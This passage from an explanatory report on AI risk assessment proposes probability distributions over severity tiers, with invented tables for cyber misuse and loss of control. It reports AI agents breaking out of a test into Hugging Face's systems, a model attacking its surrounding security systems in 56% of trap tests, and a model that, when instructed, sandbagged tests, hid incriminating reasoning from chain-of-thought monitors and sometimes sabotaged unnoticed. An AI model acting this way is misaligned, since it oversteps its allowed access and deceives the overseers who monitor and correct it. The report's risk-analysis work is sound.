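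#### Rules that need a clear trigger

Staff sometimes have to act before anyone can produce a careful distribution. OpenAI announced its stricter controls on Astra the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. The Delphi study, by contrast, took three months to collect its distributions.

A rule could use an exceedance probability as its trigger, such as "pause development if the chance of severe harm or worse in the next year exceeds 0.5%". But two careful assessors might estimate that chance at 0.4% and 0.6%, and the company could pick the more convenient estimate. A pass-fail test of the model leaves less room for argument.

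The August rating still had this problem to some extent, because someone had to decide how much doubt was too much to rule the capability out. If any doubt is enough, every strong model triggers the rule; otherwise, the rule depends on a probability that nobody has stated. OpenAI could make the rule clearer by saying, for example, that it will treat a model as Critical once its assessors see at least a 10% chance that the model meets the definition.

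AI developers can use both capability thresholds and probability distributions over severity tiers. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine fixed requirements with probabilistic estimates. In AI, the thresholds could determine when safeguards are compulsory, and the distributions could help others judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

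### A distribution for misuse

Probabilities over severity tiers are easier to estimate for cyber misuse than for loss of control. A cyberattack has an attacker, a target and a series of steps, and there are records of what past attacks cost. SaferAI's models show that analysts can combine this information into an estimate, even if a very uncertain one.

Tests of AI models can supply some of the missing numbers. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, and an assessor uses this as partial evidence for one step of a scenario. Astra's tests are evidence about a different step, in which an attacker finds an unknown flaw and builds a way to exploit it. They do not measure how many criminals would try, or how quickly the software's owners would fix the flaw.

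Analysts can also miss whole scenarios. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A distribution covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought of, unless the assessors add an allowance for the rest.

Suppose a developer has rated the cyber misuse of a new model "severe". A fuller version of this invented rating would begin with its terms:

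- **Period:** the 12 months after release.
- **Condition:** the public version is available with its current safeguards.
- **Harm:** the cost of the worst single attack that would have failed without the model.

The tiers below follow the Delphi study's financial thresholds, except that "severe" extends to $100 billion to close the gap.

| Tier | Cost of the worst attack | Best estimate | Range | Main evidence |
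|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or under $10,000 | 10% | 5–20% | Police and insurance records |
| Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | 35% | 25–45% | Police and insurance records |
| Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 45% | 30–55% | Insurance records, tests of the model |
| Severe | $100 million to $100 billion | 9.5% | 4–20% | A few past attacks, tests of the model |
| Catastrophic | Over $100 billion | 0.5% | 0.05–3% | Expert judgement |

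The most likely tier is "substantial", and there is a 10% chance of severe harm or worse. A reader could not tell either of these from the word "severe". The best estimate for catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of six to ten, while the estimate for minor harm is probably within about ten percentage points.

A probability distribution over severity tiers applies only to a particular set of safeguards and users. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A developer that did the same would need a second distribution for the restricted version, which would have fewer, more carefully chosen users but looser safeguards. The developer would also have to replace both distributions if it changed the safeguards or gave more people access.

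### A distribution for loss of control

There is no agreed list of the steps in a loss-of-control scenario. Jackson and colleagues note that experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about how the scenarios unfold and about the values of their most important parameters. The loss-of-control preprint assigned a probability to every step, but its overall estimate could triple if the barriers failed together.

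The rating also has to cover the company's own training and tests before release. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by a model as a separate path to harm from misuse, and points out that they can happen during development as well as after release.

#### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is direct evidence about the lower severity tiers. If an analyst had expected such a break-in once every 20 years, she would have put the chance of one in any given year at about 5%. She should now expect them more often, at least under similar conditions.

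The conditions limit what she can conclude. OpenAI tested its production safeguards afterwards and believes they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the incident is better evidence about agents in poorly isolated tests than about agents the public uses.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol did so in 56% of the tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. After 100 tests without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. It could be higher outside the laboratory if the model recognised the test.

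Neither the incident nor the trap shows how likely people are to lose control permanently. To estimate that, analysts would need to know whether a model could hide its aims for a long time, act on them in many places at once and resist every attempt to stop it. They could not learn this from a thousand small break-ins if the agents that caused them made no effort to keep control afterwards.

Some of OpenAI's other results are relevant to the top tier, and they are less reassuring. The company monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text the model writes while working through a problem. Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that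 these findings come largely from tests in which it asked for such behaviour.

Astra therefore seems less likely than Sol to overstep its limits, but harder to catch if it does. An assessor using a distribution could show both differences by lowering the probabilities of minor and substantial harm and widening the range for catastrophe, whereas a single rating can only go up, go down or stay the same.

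#### Two theories, two distributions

Where experts disagree about how a harm would come about, a developer can publish a distribution for each theory. In the next invented example, the developer rates loss of control "catastrophic". The fuller version of this rating covers two years of development and public use with the current safeguards, and counts the worst unauthorised action by any agent running the model. If the time and the number of deaths fall in different tiers, the worse tier applies.

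Under one theory, models go wrong in visible ways, so developers notice and correct most problems. Under the other, a capable model may hide aims of its own. The last column weights the first theory at 80% and the second at 20%.

| Tier | Worst unauthorised action | Visible errors | Hidden aims | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or none that leaves the developer's systems | 70% | 55% | 67% |
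| Minor | Reaches other systems; people stop it within a day; no deaths | 24% | 25% | 24.2% |
| Substantial | People need up to a month to stop it, or 1 to 99 die | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Severe | People need more than a month, or 100 to a million die | 0.95% | 7% | 2.2% |
| Catastrophic | Nobody can stop it, or more than a million die | 0.05% | 3% | 0.6% |

The two theories give nearly the same probability of minor harm, for which the developer could cite real incidents and tests. Their probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 60, and the developer would have to rely on expert judgement to estimate them. The theory of hidden aims accounts for about 94% of the combined probability of catastrophe, although it has only 20% of the weight.

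Readers can change the weights. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2% if the second theory gets a weight of 5%, and 1.5% if it gets 50%. The 3% is also very uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%, the chance of catastrophe across those weights ranges from about 0.06% to 15%, and the developer should print that range next to the 0.6%.

A regulator with a limit of 1% could not tell from this range whether the model was acceptable, but it could see what to find out next. Data on another year of small break-ins would mostly improve the estimates for the lower tiers. A reliable test for hidden aims would move the estimated chance of catastrophe towards 0.05% if the model had none, and to 3% or more if it had any.
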